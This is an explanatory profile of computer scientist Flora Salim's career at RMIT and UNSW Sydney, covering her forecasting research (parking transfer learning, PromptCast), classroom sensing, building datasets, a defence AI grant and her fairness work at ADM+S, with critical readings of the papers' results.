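# Flora Salim's career from RMIT to UNSW Sydney and the ADM+S research centre

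## Education and the years at RMIT University

Flora Salim is a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney who builds machine-learning models of how people move around cities and use buildings, vehicles and devices. She works mostly with time series, which are repeated measurements of the same thing over time, such as a building's hourly electricity use. Traffic counts from many road sites are also spatio-temporal data, because they record place as well as time. Much of her work belongs to ubiquitous computing, the study of computing in everyday surroundings through phones, wearables and sensors.

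Data of this kind quickly become outdated because people change their habits and sensors break, and a town that has just installed its first sensors has no past data for a model to learn from. A model that forecasts well in one place or year can therefore fail in the next. Salim worked on versions of this problem at RMIT University in Melbourne, which she joined after her doctorate and left in 2022 as a professor. The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds much of the country's university research, gave her early support.

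### Monash and the thesis on road intersections

Salim took an honours degree in computing at Monash University, also in Melbourne, between June 2002 and July 2003, according to an older profile on the website of CRUISE (Context Recognition and Urban Intelligence), the research group she leads. The profile also lists a job as senior software engineer at Mediaproxy before her PhD. According to RMIT, she also worked in software at Xenon Systems.

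Salim began her doctorate on road safety at Monash on 1 June 2005. In *A Context-Aware Framework for Intersection Collision Avoidance* (2008), she objected that most collision-warning systems suited only one particular intersection. Her system would instead mine data from an intersection for its typical collision patterns and store them in a knowledge base. As vehicles approached, it would use the patterns to pick out those at high risk and run the collision calculation only on them. This would leave fewer pairs of vehicles to check. Twenty vehicles near a crossing make 190 possible pairs, and a warning that has to wait for 190 checks may come too late. Salim measured the method's speed and accuracy in simulation. She had written an earlier conference paper about the same idea, *Collision pattern modeling and real-time collision detection at road intersections* (2007), with Seng Loke, A.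 Rakotonirainy, B. Srinivasan and S. Krishnaswamy.

Sources give different years for Salim's degree. Her project page gives 8 August 2008 as the completion date, and Monash's catalogue entry for her thesis gives 2008 as the year of award. Her author profile at The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics, dates the award to May 2009, and her later biographies also give 2009. The difference most likely reflects the usual wait between finishing a thesis and graduating.

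### Posts at RMIT

Her first post at RMIT was a research fellowship in the Spatial Information Architecture Laboratory. From 2012 to 2015 she held a lectureship and an ARC postdoctoral fellowship meant for work with industry. Women in Transport, an Australian government site that profiles women in the sector, lists her later positions as senior lecturer, associate professor and professor.

Neither that page nor RMIT's profile dates her promotions, but other pages narrow them down. She was a senior lecturer on 5 February 2018, when RMIT's *Forget predictive text* announced a project with Microsoft. By some point after February 2019, The Conversation listed her as an associate professor, though a leftover line lower in the same profile still says "Senior Lecturer". She was a full professor before she moved to Sydney. *Prof Flora Salim*, ADM+S's notice of her appointment to the ARC's College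 of Experts, already uses the title and places her at RMIT. She was at first an Associate Investigator at ADM+S, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a multi-university centre based at RMIT.

She also became co-deputy director of RMIT's Centre for Information Discovery and Data Analytics. Her own group was called IoT Analytics around 2019, after the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects with networked sensors. It later became CRUISE.

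### Fellowships and awards

RMIT's profile lists an IBM Smarter Planet Industry Skills Innovation Award for 2010 and the ARC fellowship for 2012 but doesn't describe the project behind either. The purpose of the later fellowships is clearer.

In October 2018 Salim won a Victoria Fellowship, a state government award for early-career researchers. Up to twelve researchers a year receive up to $18,000 each for a study mission overseas, according to veski's *Victoria Prize for Science & Innovation Victoria Fellowships 2018* (2018). Its account of her mission describes navigation apps and fitness trackers as each working in a single domain, with little information about the rest of the user's day. Salim wanted assistants that could draw on a person's wider situation. RMIT (2018) reported that she would use the money for a six-month sabbatical at the University of Kassel in Germany and the University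 of Cambridge in England, working with industry partners on personal assistant apps.

Both visits took place in 2019. She also had a Humboldt Research Fellowship for experienced researchers, which brings established academics to Germany. The Humboldt Foundation lists its start date as 1 August 2019 and her host as Klaus David, who holds the chair for communication technology at Kassel. The foundation also lists context awareness and intelligent assistants among her subjects, so the German and Victorian awards seem to have supported one line of work. She received a Humboldt-Bayer Fellowship from the Bayer Foundation the same year. RMIT calls her a visiting professor at both universities, while Women in Transport calls her a "Visiting Associate Professor", which fits her rank at the time.

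RMIT gave her the Vice-Chancellor's Award for Research Excellence in the early-career category (2016), a prize for supervising research students (2017), the Award for Research Impact in technology (2018) and an Industry Media Star Award (2019). During these years she was an associate editor of the journal *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies* and an area editor of *Pervasive and Mobile Computing*. According to her profiles, her research funding came to over $3 million in the five years to about 2019, and to more than $10 million over ten years by the time she left RMIT.

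### Digital assistants and the work with Microsoft

The plan for the sabbatical grew out of an existing project. In February 2018 Microsoft and RMIT launched the Cortana Intelligence Institute, a jointly funded effort to improve Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant. Salim and Mark Sanderson, an RMIT specialist in information retrieval, were its co-chief investigators. According to Microsoft's *New institute explores the future of Cortana*, assistants at the time could answer a weather query or set a reminder, and the company wanted one that could help with tasks involving several steps. To do that, the software would have to work out what a person was doing. RMIT announced an 18-month project, but its later project page lists the dates as January 2018 to January 2020.

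As part of the groundwork, Trippas, Spina and colleagues (2019) surveyed people about the tasks they perform at work for *Learning About Work Tasks to Inform Intelligent Assistant Design*. In *Intelligent Task Recognition*, Liono, Rahaman and colleagues (2020) followed 17 people for four weeks, including students, casual workers and professionals. Software on the participants' devices logged sensor readings and app use, and the participants answered prompts about what they were doing, a method psychologists call experience sampling. From these records the researchers tried to recognise tasks such as planning, documentation, meal breaks and family care. They sorted the evidence into cyber activity (apps and online behaviour), physical activity and social activity, and found that considering all three mattered most for work-related tasks. The study showed that the problem is workable, but 17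 people are too few to show how such a system would perform across a workforce.

The collaboration also produced a patent. According to an RMIT page, the team came up with about ten patent ideas in one session and put four to Microsoft's lawyers, and one application had been lodged when the page was written. *Scheduling Tasks Based on Cyber-Physical-Social Contexts* describes software that receives a stream of a user's activities, identifies the tasks in it and classifies each by its context. The software then recommends doing tasks together if they share an online tool, a place or a set of collaborators. For example, three tasks that need the same colleague would be handled in one meeting. Patent Leaderboard, a site that compiles US patent records, lists the grant under Microsoft as number 11,741,437, dated 29 August 2023. Salim's co-inventors are Ryen White, Omar Shaya, Kevin Carter, Yongli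 Ren and Jonathan Liono.

### Forecasting pedestrians and parking

Liono had also worked with Salim on forecasting pedestrian numbers in Melbourne. The City of Melbourne counts pedestrians with thermal and laser sensors at many points, and *Predicting the city foot traffic with pedestrian sensor data* (Liono, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used the historical counts to predict future ones. Co-author Will Mcintosh worked for the City. The model was an ARIMA, a standard statistical method that removes any trend from a series, then forecasts the next value from recent values and the errors of recent forecasts. It handled both weekday and weekend patterns, beat the other models tested at short range and, according to the paper, stayed accurate up to 16 days ahead. Salim later described the work for Women in Transport as hourly forecasts for the next 14 days, which the City could use to manage crowds.

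Mornington Peninsula Shire, a coastal district south of Melbourne, wanted to predict where visitors would find parking, but it didn't have years of parking data as Melbourne did. With support from a shire grant, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2020) set out in *FADACS* to train a model on Melbourne's data and adapt it to Rye. The test site was a town of about 8,400 people some 100 km from Melbourne. They had 35.9 million records from central Melbourne for 2017, and 179,288 from Rye for 17 November 2019 to 20 February 2020.

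The researchers first cleaned the parking data, over half of which was corrupt, with impossible durations or overlapping stays. Single spaces were also too erratic to predict, so they grouped neighbouring spaces with the same parking rules into lots (912 in Melbourne) and predicted the share of each lot's spaces in use. Each input to the model covered the previous 30 minutes in six steps, along with the time, the weather and the number of nearby restaurants and other attractions, open or closed. The model then forecast occupancy 5, 15 and 30 minutes ahead.

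The Melbourne model could not simply be run in Rye, because some of the relationships it had learned were reversed there. The researchers compared a February in each place and found that lots in Melbourne were fuller when more places within a kilometre were open (a correlation of 0.34), while lots in Rye were emptier (−0.32). Warm weather also went with fuller lots in Melbourne but emptier ones in Rye.

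FADACS deals with this in stages:

1. The researchers train two linked networks on Melbourne data, where they know the right answers. An encoder compresses each half-hour of input into a short list of numbers, a code, and a regressor turns the code into an occupancy forecast. The encoder is a ConvLSTM, a type of neural network that handles patterns across space and time together.
2. They freeze the Melbourne encoder and train a second encoder for Rye against an opponent, the discriminator. The discriminator, D, receives codes from both encoders and outputs the probability that a code came from Melbourne. Training adjusts D to reduce −log D(Melbourne code) − log(1 − D(Rye code)), averaged over the samples, which rewards it for telling the towns apart. Training adjusts the Rye encoder to reduce −log D(Rye code), which rewards it for codes that pass as Melbourne's. This step needs inputs from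 Rye but no correct forecasts to copy.
3. They attach the Rye encoder to the Melbourne regressor. If the second stage has worked, Rye's codes now resemble the codes that the regressor already knows how to read, and it can forecast for a town on which nobody trained it.

The test was limited to six days of parking data from Rye. The table gives the average error in percentage points of occupancy, so with an error of 5, a forecast of 60% full was typically 5 points too high or too low. The LSTM is a network designed to handle time but not space, and the simple network has no special handling for either.

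| Model | 5 minutes ahead | 15 minutes ahead | 30 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADACS | 4.70 | 12.16 | 16.94 |
| ConvLSTM, carried over from Melbourne | 6.07 | 10.91 | 13.85 |
| LSTM, carried over from Melbourne | 8.29 | 10.35 | 12.73 |
| Simple network with the same adversarial step | 8.45 | 11.51 | 17.74 |
| ConvLSTM trained on the full Rye data | 3.74 | 6.77 | 10.05 |

For forecasts five minutes ahead, FADACS was clearly the best of the transferred models and not far behind a model with all of Rye's data. At 15 minutes it was the worst of the four, and at 30 minutes both of the simpler transferred models beat it. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the model's complexity and the limited tuning they could do, and still judge it the best overall. That seems generous. In their full-data experiment, a forecast that just repeated the historical average had an error of 6.00 points,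 a single figure they give for all horizons. If it holds for each, the average beat every model in the table at 15 and 30 minutes. A town would still need enough past data to compute that average.

Salim has since described the project as a response to COVID-19. According to the account on Women in Transport, the sensors were installed at the start of the lockdown in early 2020, when behaviour changed and ordinary training data ran short. But the Rye data in the paper end on 20 February 2020, before Victoria's first lockdown. The published result supports her claim about six days of data, at least for very short-term forecasts, but it does not test whether the method works during a shock like the pandemic.

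### Engagement in the classroom

The best-known project of the RMIT years applied similar sensing to people indoors. In *n-Gage*, Gao, Shao and colleagues (2020) asked whether sensors could estimate how engaged pupils were in class, which schools usually measure with questionnaires. Over four weeks in 2019, they collected data from 23 pupils aged 15 to 17 and six teachers across 144 classes at a private high school. Everyone wore a wristband that recorded movement, pulse, skin temperature and electrodermal activity, the small changes in skin conductivity that come with sweating. Weather stations in the classrooms measured temperature, humidity, sound and carbon dioxide.

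Three times a day, the pupils could fill in a five-item survey about the class they had just left. It covered behavioural engagement (paying attention), emotional engagement (enjoying the class) and cognitive engagement (questioning one's own understanding). The model combined many small decision trees to predict these answers. The researchers always tested it on pupils whose data had not been used to train it, which is a stricter test than predicting further answers from pupils already in the training data.

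Predictions of overall engagement from the wristband sensors had an average error of 0.602 on a scale of 1 to 5. Random guesses drawn from the distribution of scores had an error of 0.891, and the paper emphasizes that gap. Guessing the average score every time is a harder baseline to beat, with an error of 0.641. Compared with that baseline, the sensors reduced the error by about 6% for overall engagement and by 7 to 10% for the separate kinds of engagement, so they did detect some differences in engagement, but not much.

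The survey is another weakness, since pupils returned only 35% of the possible responses, leaving 331 usable records after cleaning. The two pupils with the largest typical errors were also much less engaged than the rest, and a teacher would most want such a system to find pupils like them. The paper's advice to ventilate classrooms rests on a negative correlation between peak carbon dioxide and cognitive engagement. This correlation missed the 1% significance level that the paper marks for its firmer results, although earlier research suggests that stuffy air may well dull attention. The journal gave *n-Gage* a Distinguished Paper Award in 2021.

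Nan Gao, its first author, and Wei Shao, who shared first authorship of *FADACS*, were among Salim's closest collaborators in these years. Mohammad Saiedur Rahaman worked on the parking, classroom and Microsoft studies. Hao Xue, a later collaborator, published with Salim on human mobility in 2021, and the two went on to develop PromptCast, a method that turns forecasting into a language task. In April 2022, as UNSW had announced, Salim moved there to take up the Cisco Chair in Digital Transport. RMIT retained her as an honorary professor.

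## The Cisco chair and research leadership at UNSW Sydney

Salim was the first person to hold the Cisco chair. UNSW announced her appointment in February 2022 and she started in April. Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, already worked with the university through Innovation Central Sydney, a campus centre that develops uses for networked sensors. The new post extended the partnership to transport research. UNSW listed its subjects as mobile networks, behaviour analysis, multi-vehicle planning, resource allocation and transport modelling. The university hoped the research would reduce delays from vehicle breakdowns and allow potholes to be detected automatically. Reg Johnson, Cisco's director of education and strategic industries, spoke more generally of safer, more efficient and more sustainable transport.

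Salim's most concrete reason for taking the job was data. The chair gave her access to Cisco's platforms and to datasets that, she said, researchers outside industry can usually only wish for. She also expected to work with Transport for NSW, the state transport agency, and liked the direct route from research to industry. She thought movement data would be useful well beyond transport, in areas such as pandemic management, supply chains, energy and defence. Two of her main projects were later in energy and defence.

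Campbell (2022), in *Prof Flora Salim appointed Cisco Chair in Digital Transport at UNSW*, placed the post in a Centre for Critical Digital Infrastructure, which Aaron Quigley, the head of the computer science school, called "proposed" in the same article. By November 2024, when the NSW Smart Sensing Network (NSSN) profiled Salim for *National AI month*, the chair's title had changed to the Cisco Chair of Digital Transport & AI.

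It is unclear whether Salim still holds the Cisco chair. UNSW listed it on her research profile in February 2026, and *Professor Flora Salim*, her profile at a carbon research centre called dfCO2, still listed it in August. But the two biographies share most of their wording, so the later one may just be a copy of an old text. UNSW's announcement of her defence project in January 2026 and Salim's own website in June both left out the chair and instead named her as a professor and as Deputy Director (Engagement) of the UNSW AI Institute. ADM+S did not mention the chair in October either. People rarely omit a named chair, so she may well have given it up, but none of these sources gives an end date.

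### PromptCast

Salim's best-known work on forecasting with language models began before she moved to UNSW. She told NSSN that she and Hao Xue, then her postdoctoral researcher, started using language processing to forecast time series in 2021. Xue has since become one of her most frequent co-authors, on subjects including traffic, energy use and wearable sensors.

Most forecasting models use numbers as both input and output. In *PromptCast*, Xue and Salim (2022) asked whether a language model could forecast if they wrote the numbers into a sentence. They used foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. These models had learned from ordinary English text, with no special training on time series. *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* published the paper in 2023.

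In one of the paper's examples, the prompt lists the daily electricity use of a customer labelled client 50 from Friday 16 May to Friday 30 May 2014, starting at 8,975 kWh and ending at 8,329 kWh. This is followed by a question about how much the client will use on Saturday 31 May. The correct answer is also a sentence: "This client will consume 8337 kWh of electricity." The researchers fine-tuned each language model, training it further on thousands of these pairs of prompts and answers, so that it learned to write the answer when given the prompt. During testing, a short program extracted the number from the model's sentence, and the researchers compared it with the true figure.

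Salim used the same sentence to explain the method to NSSN, but there it answered a question about the next week's consumption. In the paper, the sentence gives the recorded consumption for one day, not a model's forecast. That day would also have been easy to forecast. Repeating Friday's figure would have missed by only 8 kWh, while using the 15-day average of about 8,058 kWh would have missed by 279 kWh.

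Xue and Salim compared ten language models with both of these simple guesses, a standard statistical method and several neural networks built for numerical data. Four of those networks used the Transformer, the design that also underlies language models. The dataset contained 311,932 examples from three sources: daily temperatures in 110 cities, the electricity use of 50 customers, and visitor numbers at 324 places such as shops and parks. For each source, they used roughly the first 70% of the period for training and the last 20% for testing.

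The table shows the average size of the error for forecasts one day ahead. "Best" means the lowest error in each column, so the model can differ between columns.

| Method | Temperature (°F) | Electricity (kWh) | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's value | 4.99 | 381 | 7.69 |
| Historical average | 6.32 | 455 | 6.22 |
| Best numerical model | 4.84 | 349 | 5.83 |
| Best fine-tuned language model | 4.71 | 351 | 5.79 |
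| GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning | 6.42 | 1,321 | 6.83 |
| Best numerical model, trained only on the other two sources | 34.53 | 425 | 15.93 |
| Best language model, trained only on the other two sources | 5.18 | 418 | 5.96 |

The fine-tuned language models roughly matched the numerical ones, doing about 3% better on temperature and coming close to a tie in the other two columns. This was surprising in 2022 for models that had learned from English text. The forecasts themselves were only modestly good, since the best language model cut the error by only 6 to 8% compared with the better of the two simple guesses. Language models also did worse than the numerical Transformers when forecasting seven days at once.

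Two of Xue and Salim's experiments help show how much the language itself contributed. In the first, they trained the models from scratch, without the earlier training on English text. That earlier training had lowered the error of Bart, one of the stronger models, by about 4 to 7%. In the second, they simplified the prompts. On the electricity data, a model called Bigbird had an error of 384 kWh with only a string of numbers, 378 with a sentence without dates, and 351 with the full prompt. The sentence made little difference on this data and the dates made more, probably because electricity use depends on the day of the week and the season.

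Xue and Salim emphasize the last two rows of the table, where the models forecast a kind of data that they had not trained on. The language models won easily on temperature and visitors, which Xue and Salim see as evidence of strong generalization. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because repeating yesterday's value would have beaten the language models on both temperature and electricity. Some of the numerical models also seem to have failed because the electricity figures were much larger than anything in their training data. One version of the basic Transformer had trained on temperatures and visitor counts, none of them above 383, and had apparently never learned to produce large numbers. It was wrong by 11,289 kWh on average when typical use was 11,479, so its forecasts must have been close to zero. A language model can take the rough size of its answer from the figures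 in the prompt.

Xue and Salim tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in August 2023 and left out GPT-4 because of the cost. GPT-3.5 did badly, giving no usable number for 83% of the visitor questions and often replying that it could not tell. When it did answer, it mostly averaged the figures in the prompt. The models in the table are now several generations old, so their errors are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

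On her website, Salim describes PromptCast as widely recognised for introducing large language models to time-series work. PromptCast itself claims only to be the first paper, as far as its authors knew, to treat general time-series forecasting as a language task without changing the model's design. Salim seems to consider whether to use these models an open question, since the title of her keynote at the 2024 ACM SIGSPATIAL conference began "LLMs it (or not!)".

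### Data from buildings

In her work on buildings, Salim again needed a model trained in one place to work in another, as she had with parking in Rye. Large buildings record thousands of measurements, but each management system labels them differently. Software written for one building therefore can't identify the readings from another, and an engineer has to match them by hand.

*BTS* (Prabowo, Lin and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Salim and Xue, presents the Building TimeSeries dataset, which is meant to help researchers automate this. The data come from a platform run by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and cover three buildings at undisclosed locations in Australia from January 2021 to January 2024. The dataset contains 14,547 time series, including temperatures, electrical power, alarms and thermostat settings. The only comparable public dataset the researchers found had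 337, from one office building in Berkeley, California. They labelled all the data in the new dataset with the Brick schema, a standard vocabulary that also records where each sensor is and what equipment it belongs to.

The paper sets two tasks. In the first, a model has to work out from the readings alone what kind of measurement a series contains, which would replace the matching by hand. In the second, it has to forecast readings in a building without further training there. Prabowo and colleagues deliberately left errors in the data, such as temperature readings that suddenly fall to zero, so that others can test how well their methods handle such errors. More than half of the measurement types occur in only one of the buildings. That makes the tasks realistic and hard, but three buildings are very few for judging whether a model would work in others.

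Other researchers could not use all of the dataset at first. *BiTSA* (December 2024), which describes a tool for analysing building energy use, noted that the data for two of the three buildings were not yet public. *Exploring Capabilities of Time Series Foundation Models in Building Analytics* (2024) used 105 sensor streams from the third. Salim's group used the dataset for a public competition, the Brick-by-Brick Challenge, in which entrants classified the time series by type. She reports more than 1,800 submissions, though one entrant can submit many times. The dataset and the competition came out of the Digital Infrastructure Energy Flexibility project, a CSIRO-led consortium that aims to reduce emissions from buildings in New South Wales.

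### Carbon and defence projects

Salim leads the fourth program, on analytics and machine learning for carbon performance, at dfCO2, an ARC training centre due to run from 2024 to 2029. The centre deals with carbon emissions over the whole life of infrastructure, which can include making the materials as well as running the finished structure.

Her defence project received the largest single grant for which UNSW has given a figure. In January 2026 the university announced $3,220,633 from the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, an Australian defence innovation program. The money is for multimodal foundation models, which combine several kinds of data, such as images, text and sensor readings. Templeton writes in *UNSW Sydney lands $3m Defence project to build next-gen AI* that the models should keep learning as conditions change and work with unpredictable data and intermittent connections.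 Salim leads the project with Salil Kanhere, Rahat Masood and Aditya Joshi as fellow chief investigators.

The project also has to protect the models from attack. Templeton describes security defences "that are not currently available" for multimodal AI and gives two examples: filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to resist. Both techniques are well established, so the new part must be making them work across several kinds of data at once. Templeton's article does not discuss it, but these defences may also conflict with the aim of continual learning, because a model that updates itself in the field can learn from data that an enemy has planted, and tests run before deployment only cover the model as it was then.

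Salim also had earlier defence funders, including Northrop Grumman and Rheinmetall. Her UNSW profile lists more than $20 million in research and industry funding, twice the figure it gave in 2022. Each total covers the previous ten years, so some grants may appear in both. She was the lead or only chief investigator on more than half the grants in the newer total.

### Editorial and committee roles

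Salim's website has the fullest list of her professional roles, and those described here as current were on it in June 2026 unless another source is named. She is associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Pervasive Computing* and serves on the boards of *Machine Learning*, two ACM journals (one on intelligent systems and one on spatial algorithms), and the ubiquitous computing journal she was already editing at RMIT. She joined *Scientific Data*, a Nature Portfolio journal for datasets, in 2025. She was an area editor of *Pervasive and Mobile Computing* when she arrived at UNSW, but her website no longer lists that role.

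Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where area chairs oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers. Salim has been an area chair for most of the main machine learning and data mining conferences, including NeurIPS, ICLR and KDD. As general co-chair, she helped run MobileHCI in 2024 and PAKDD, a data-mining conference, in 2026. Those roles last for one meeting, but her position on the steering committee of UbiComp, the main ubiquitous computing conference, is longer-term. She held it in 2022, and UNSW still listed it in February 2026.

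The ARC College of Experts influences other people's research more directly. Its members assess grant proposals and recommend which to fund, according to the Australian Research Council's *90 new ARC College of Experts inducted*. Hawkins and Dela Cruz (2022) reported Salim's appointment in *Prof Flora Salim appointed to ARC College of Experts*, two weeks before the news of the Cisco chair, and her website still lists her as a member.

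Since 2025 Salim has sat on the Australian Academy of Science's national committee for computing. That year she also became vice chair of an IEEE task force on AI for time-series and spatio-temporal data. She is an expert member of an International Energy Agency group on buildings that adjust their energy use to the needs of the power grid. UNSW and dfCO2 list her as an associate of ELLIS Alicante, an AI research institute in Spain.

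### Honours since 2022

As she joined UNSW, Salim won the defence and intelligence category of the 2022 Women in AI Awards for Australia and New Zealand. The university mentioned the award in its welcome that April.

Salim and her co-authors won two best-paper prizes in 2025. *XXLTraffic*, on forecasting traffic very far ahead, won best research paper at ACM SIGSPATIAL. *PAR-AdvGAN*, on generating inputs that cause AI models to make mistakes, won best paper in the research track at ECML-PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Salim also led a team that came third in a Meta competition at KDD that year.

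Stanford University and the publisher Elsevier included Salim in their 2025 list of the world's top 2% of scientists, both for her whole career and for the most recent single year. The ranking is based on how often other researchers cite her work, without a panel judging it. In 2026 Women's Agenda, an Australian news site, included her in its editorial selection of women shaping AI in the country.

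Salim's Fellowship of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) is her only honour from this period that was decided by peer election. Existing Fellows elect new ones after peer review, according to the Australian National University's *2025 Fellow of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences & Engineering*. The academy announced 34 new Fellows on 30 September 2026 in *Aussie tech science and engineering innovators join the best of the best*. *Professor Flora Salim named Fellow of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences* (Nickels, 2026) reports that her election recognised her work on human-centric AI, meaning systems designed to serve people and society better. RMIT's vice-chancellor, Alec Cameron, joined the academy in the same group.

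## Work on responsible automated decision-making at ADM+S

Salim has done most of her research on fairness through ADM+S, which she joined as an Associate Investigator while at RMIT. The centre studies automated decision-making, the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people or services. According to UNSW, it began in 2020, has ARC funding until 2027 and brings together lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists across nine universities.

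ADM+S has four research programs, each covering one part of an automated system: Data, Machines, Institutions (which set the rules) and People (who design the systems or live with the results). Four focus areas span the programs: News and Media, Mobilities, Health, and Social Services. The centre chose these areas partly because decision-making software is already common in them. Governments have also built large institutions in these areas to limit social risks, and untested software could undermine that work.

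### From Associate to Chief Investigator

Salim had run a project at ADM+S as an Associate Investigator. Dela Cruz (2022), in *Prof Flora Salim appointed to Chief Investigator at ADM+S*, announced Salim's promotion on 2 October 2022, six months after Salim started at UNSW. As a Chief Investigator, she shared responsibility for leading the ARC-funded centre. She became co-leader of the Machines program with Paul Henman of the University of Queensland and Mark Sanderson, who had led the Cortana project with her at RMIT. She also took on the Mobilities area, then called Transport and Mobilities, with Sarah Pink. She hoped that working with Pink's team would take her research beyond computer science.

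UNSW still lists Salim as a Chief Investigator on its page about the centre, but it is less clear whether she still co-leads the program and the focus area. Her ADM+S profile, *Flora Salim*, lists both roles but gives no date. It also gives the research funding total she was using in 2022, so the text is probably old.

### Transparent Machines, CARES and GenAISim

Salim led Transparent Machines before her promotion. The project looks for bias that enters a model through its data or its developers' choices, and for better ways to explain a model's decisions. The explanations it studies include counterfactuals, which tell people what would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income". ADM+S's summary of the project lists 12 publications from 2022 and 2023. They include FAT Forensics, a free software toolbox for checking a model's fairness and transparency,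 and a study of how people understand AI explanations. Others are less closely related to the theme, such as an analysis of donations after the 2019–2020 Australian bushfires.

CARES stands for Considerate and Accurate Recommender System. An ordinary recommender is designed to suit its user, which causes problems when it sends everyone to the same small café. CARES aims to share limited resources fairly and to consider people who don't use the service. Dela Cruz calls Salim a co-leader, while ADM+S names Sanderson as the lead. The project's publications cover recommendations that take a venue's capacity into account, recommenders that work worse for people with more data, and hire scooters on footpaths. Jeffrey Chan of RMIT worked on both CARES and Transparent Machines. He also co-wrote all five fairness papers on Salim's website, including studies of ride-hailing and vehicle routing.

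GenAISim belongs to the centre's second round of projects, which runs from 2024 to 2027. Salim describes it as generative AI simulation for decisions that involve several stakeholders. ADM+S says that projects in this round will use synthetic data to predict policy outcomes, which sounds like the same idea. Salim has since published papers on simulating people's movements and on building simulators automatically, but she doesn't attribute either to GenAISim, so it is unclear what the project has produced.

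### Equalised odds and the lottery problem

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023), a Transparent Machines paper, showed that a common way of making software fair to groups can make it unfair to individuals. Edward Small, an RMIT doctoral student, wrote it with Kacper Sokol of ETH Zurich, Daniel Manning, Salim and Chan. They presented it in 2024 at FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness.

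Suppose a bank uses software to approve loans. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, Ŷ be 1 if the software approves the loan, and A be the applicant's group, such as race or sex.

- Group fairness compares results between groups. A simple version, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equalised odds is a more demanding kind of group fairness. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for both y = 1 and y = 0. People who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must people who would default.
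- Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly: |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂). Here f(x) is a person's chance of approval, d measures how different two people are, and L limits how quickly the chance can change.

A credit score often separates repayers from defaulters better in one group than in another. When it does, there may be no way to satisfy equalised odds with a single cut-off for each group. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) credit the standard solution, adjusting the decisions afterwards, to a 2016 proposal by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. This method selects at random whose decisions to change, as Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*. In the version that Small and colleagues studied, each group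 has two cut-offs. The bank approves everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one and holds a lottery for those in between.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. In group A, the bank approves 70 of every 100 repayers and 30 of every 100 defaulters. The score is more accurate in group B, and the bank matches group A's rates like this:

| Score in group B | Repayers (of 100) | Defaulters (of 100) | Chance of approval |
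|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 50 | 10 | 100% |
| 40 to 69 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Below 40 | 10 | 50 | 0% |

On average the bank approves 50 + 20 = 70 of group B's repayers and 10 + 20 = 30 of its defaulters, so the two groups have equalised odds. But an applicant in group B with a score of 39 has no chance of a loan, while one with 40 has a 50% chance. Someone with 69 has no better chance than the person with 40.

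Small and colleagues found the same pattern in real credit data. The lottery gave white applicants who scored from 25 up to 50 a 50% chance of approval, although those at 25 were 6.6 times as likely to default as those at 49.5. An applicant at 24.5 had no chance, despite being almost as safe a borrower as one at 25. Black applicants in their group's lottery had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get. The researchers therefore proposed a further requirement called equalised individual odds, under which any chance of approval open to someone in one group must be open to someone in every other group.

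Their remedy is to replace the flat lottery with a chance that rises with the score. The simplest version uses two straight lines. If t₀ and t₁ are the cut-offs and p sets the average chance between them, the lines meet at the score m = t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀), where the chance is p:

- From t₀ to m, an applicant with score r has a chance of p(r − t₀) / [(1 − p)(t₁ − t₀)].
- From m to t₁, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)(t₁ − r) / [p(t₁ − t₀)].

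With the invented cut-offs of 40 and 70 and p = 0.5, the two lines form one straight line. Each extra point raises an applicant's chance by 3.3 percentage points, so an applicant with 41 has a 3% chance and one with 69 has a 97% chance.

This keeps the average chance at 50% when averaged over scores rather than people. If group B's repayers mostly score near the top of the range, more than 70 of them will now get loans and the groups will no longer match. The bank then has to find new cut-offs, as the researchers did for each of the four curve shapes they tried.

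They tested the curves on American credit scores from 2003 and on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. With cut-offs chosen only for accuracy, the gap in equalised odds was 0.28 for credit and 0.148 for COMPAS, where 0 means parity. The flat lottery and all the curves reduced both gaps to below 0.0003. The table gives the credit results for two of the four racial groups. "Steepest change" is the largest change in the chance of approval per point of score, in percentage points.

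| Rule | White: accuracy | White: steepest change | Black: accuracy | Black: steepest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat lottery | 82.42% | sudden jump | 81.48% | sudden jump |
| Straight lines | 82.44% | 4.4 | 81.48% | 22.2 |
| Quadratic curve | 82.44% | 4.6 | 81.49% | 41.6 |
| Cubic curve | 82.43% | 9.1 | 81.49% | 33.8 |
| Fourth-order curve | 82.43% | 2.7 | 81.48% | 9.2 |

The curves removed the jumps for these groups with almost no loss in performance. Small and colleagues also say the curves improve performance, but accuracy never changed by more than 0.03 percentage points on either data set and sometimes fell. The slopes can also be steep. With straight lines, one point of credit score could matter five times as much to a black applicant as to a white one.

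A more serious problem is that one group in each test gets no curve. The method brings every group down to the level of the one for which the score works worst, and that group keeps a single hard cut-off. In the credit data this group was Hispanic applicants, whose chance jumped from 0 to 100% at a score of 30. In the COMPAS data it was African-American men. Everyone in these two groups has a chance of either 0 or 100%, so the method fails the researchers' own test of individual odds for the people who were already worst off under the score. Small and colleagues accept the levelling down, arguing that it pressures the model's owner to build a better score.

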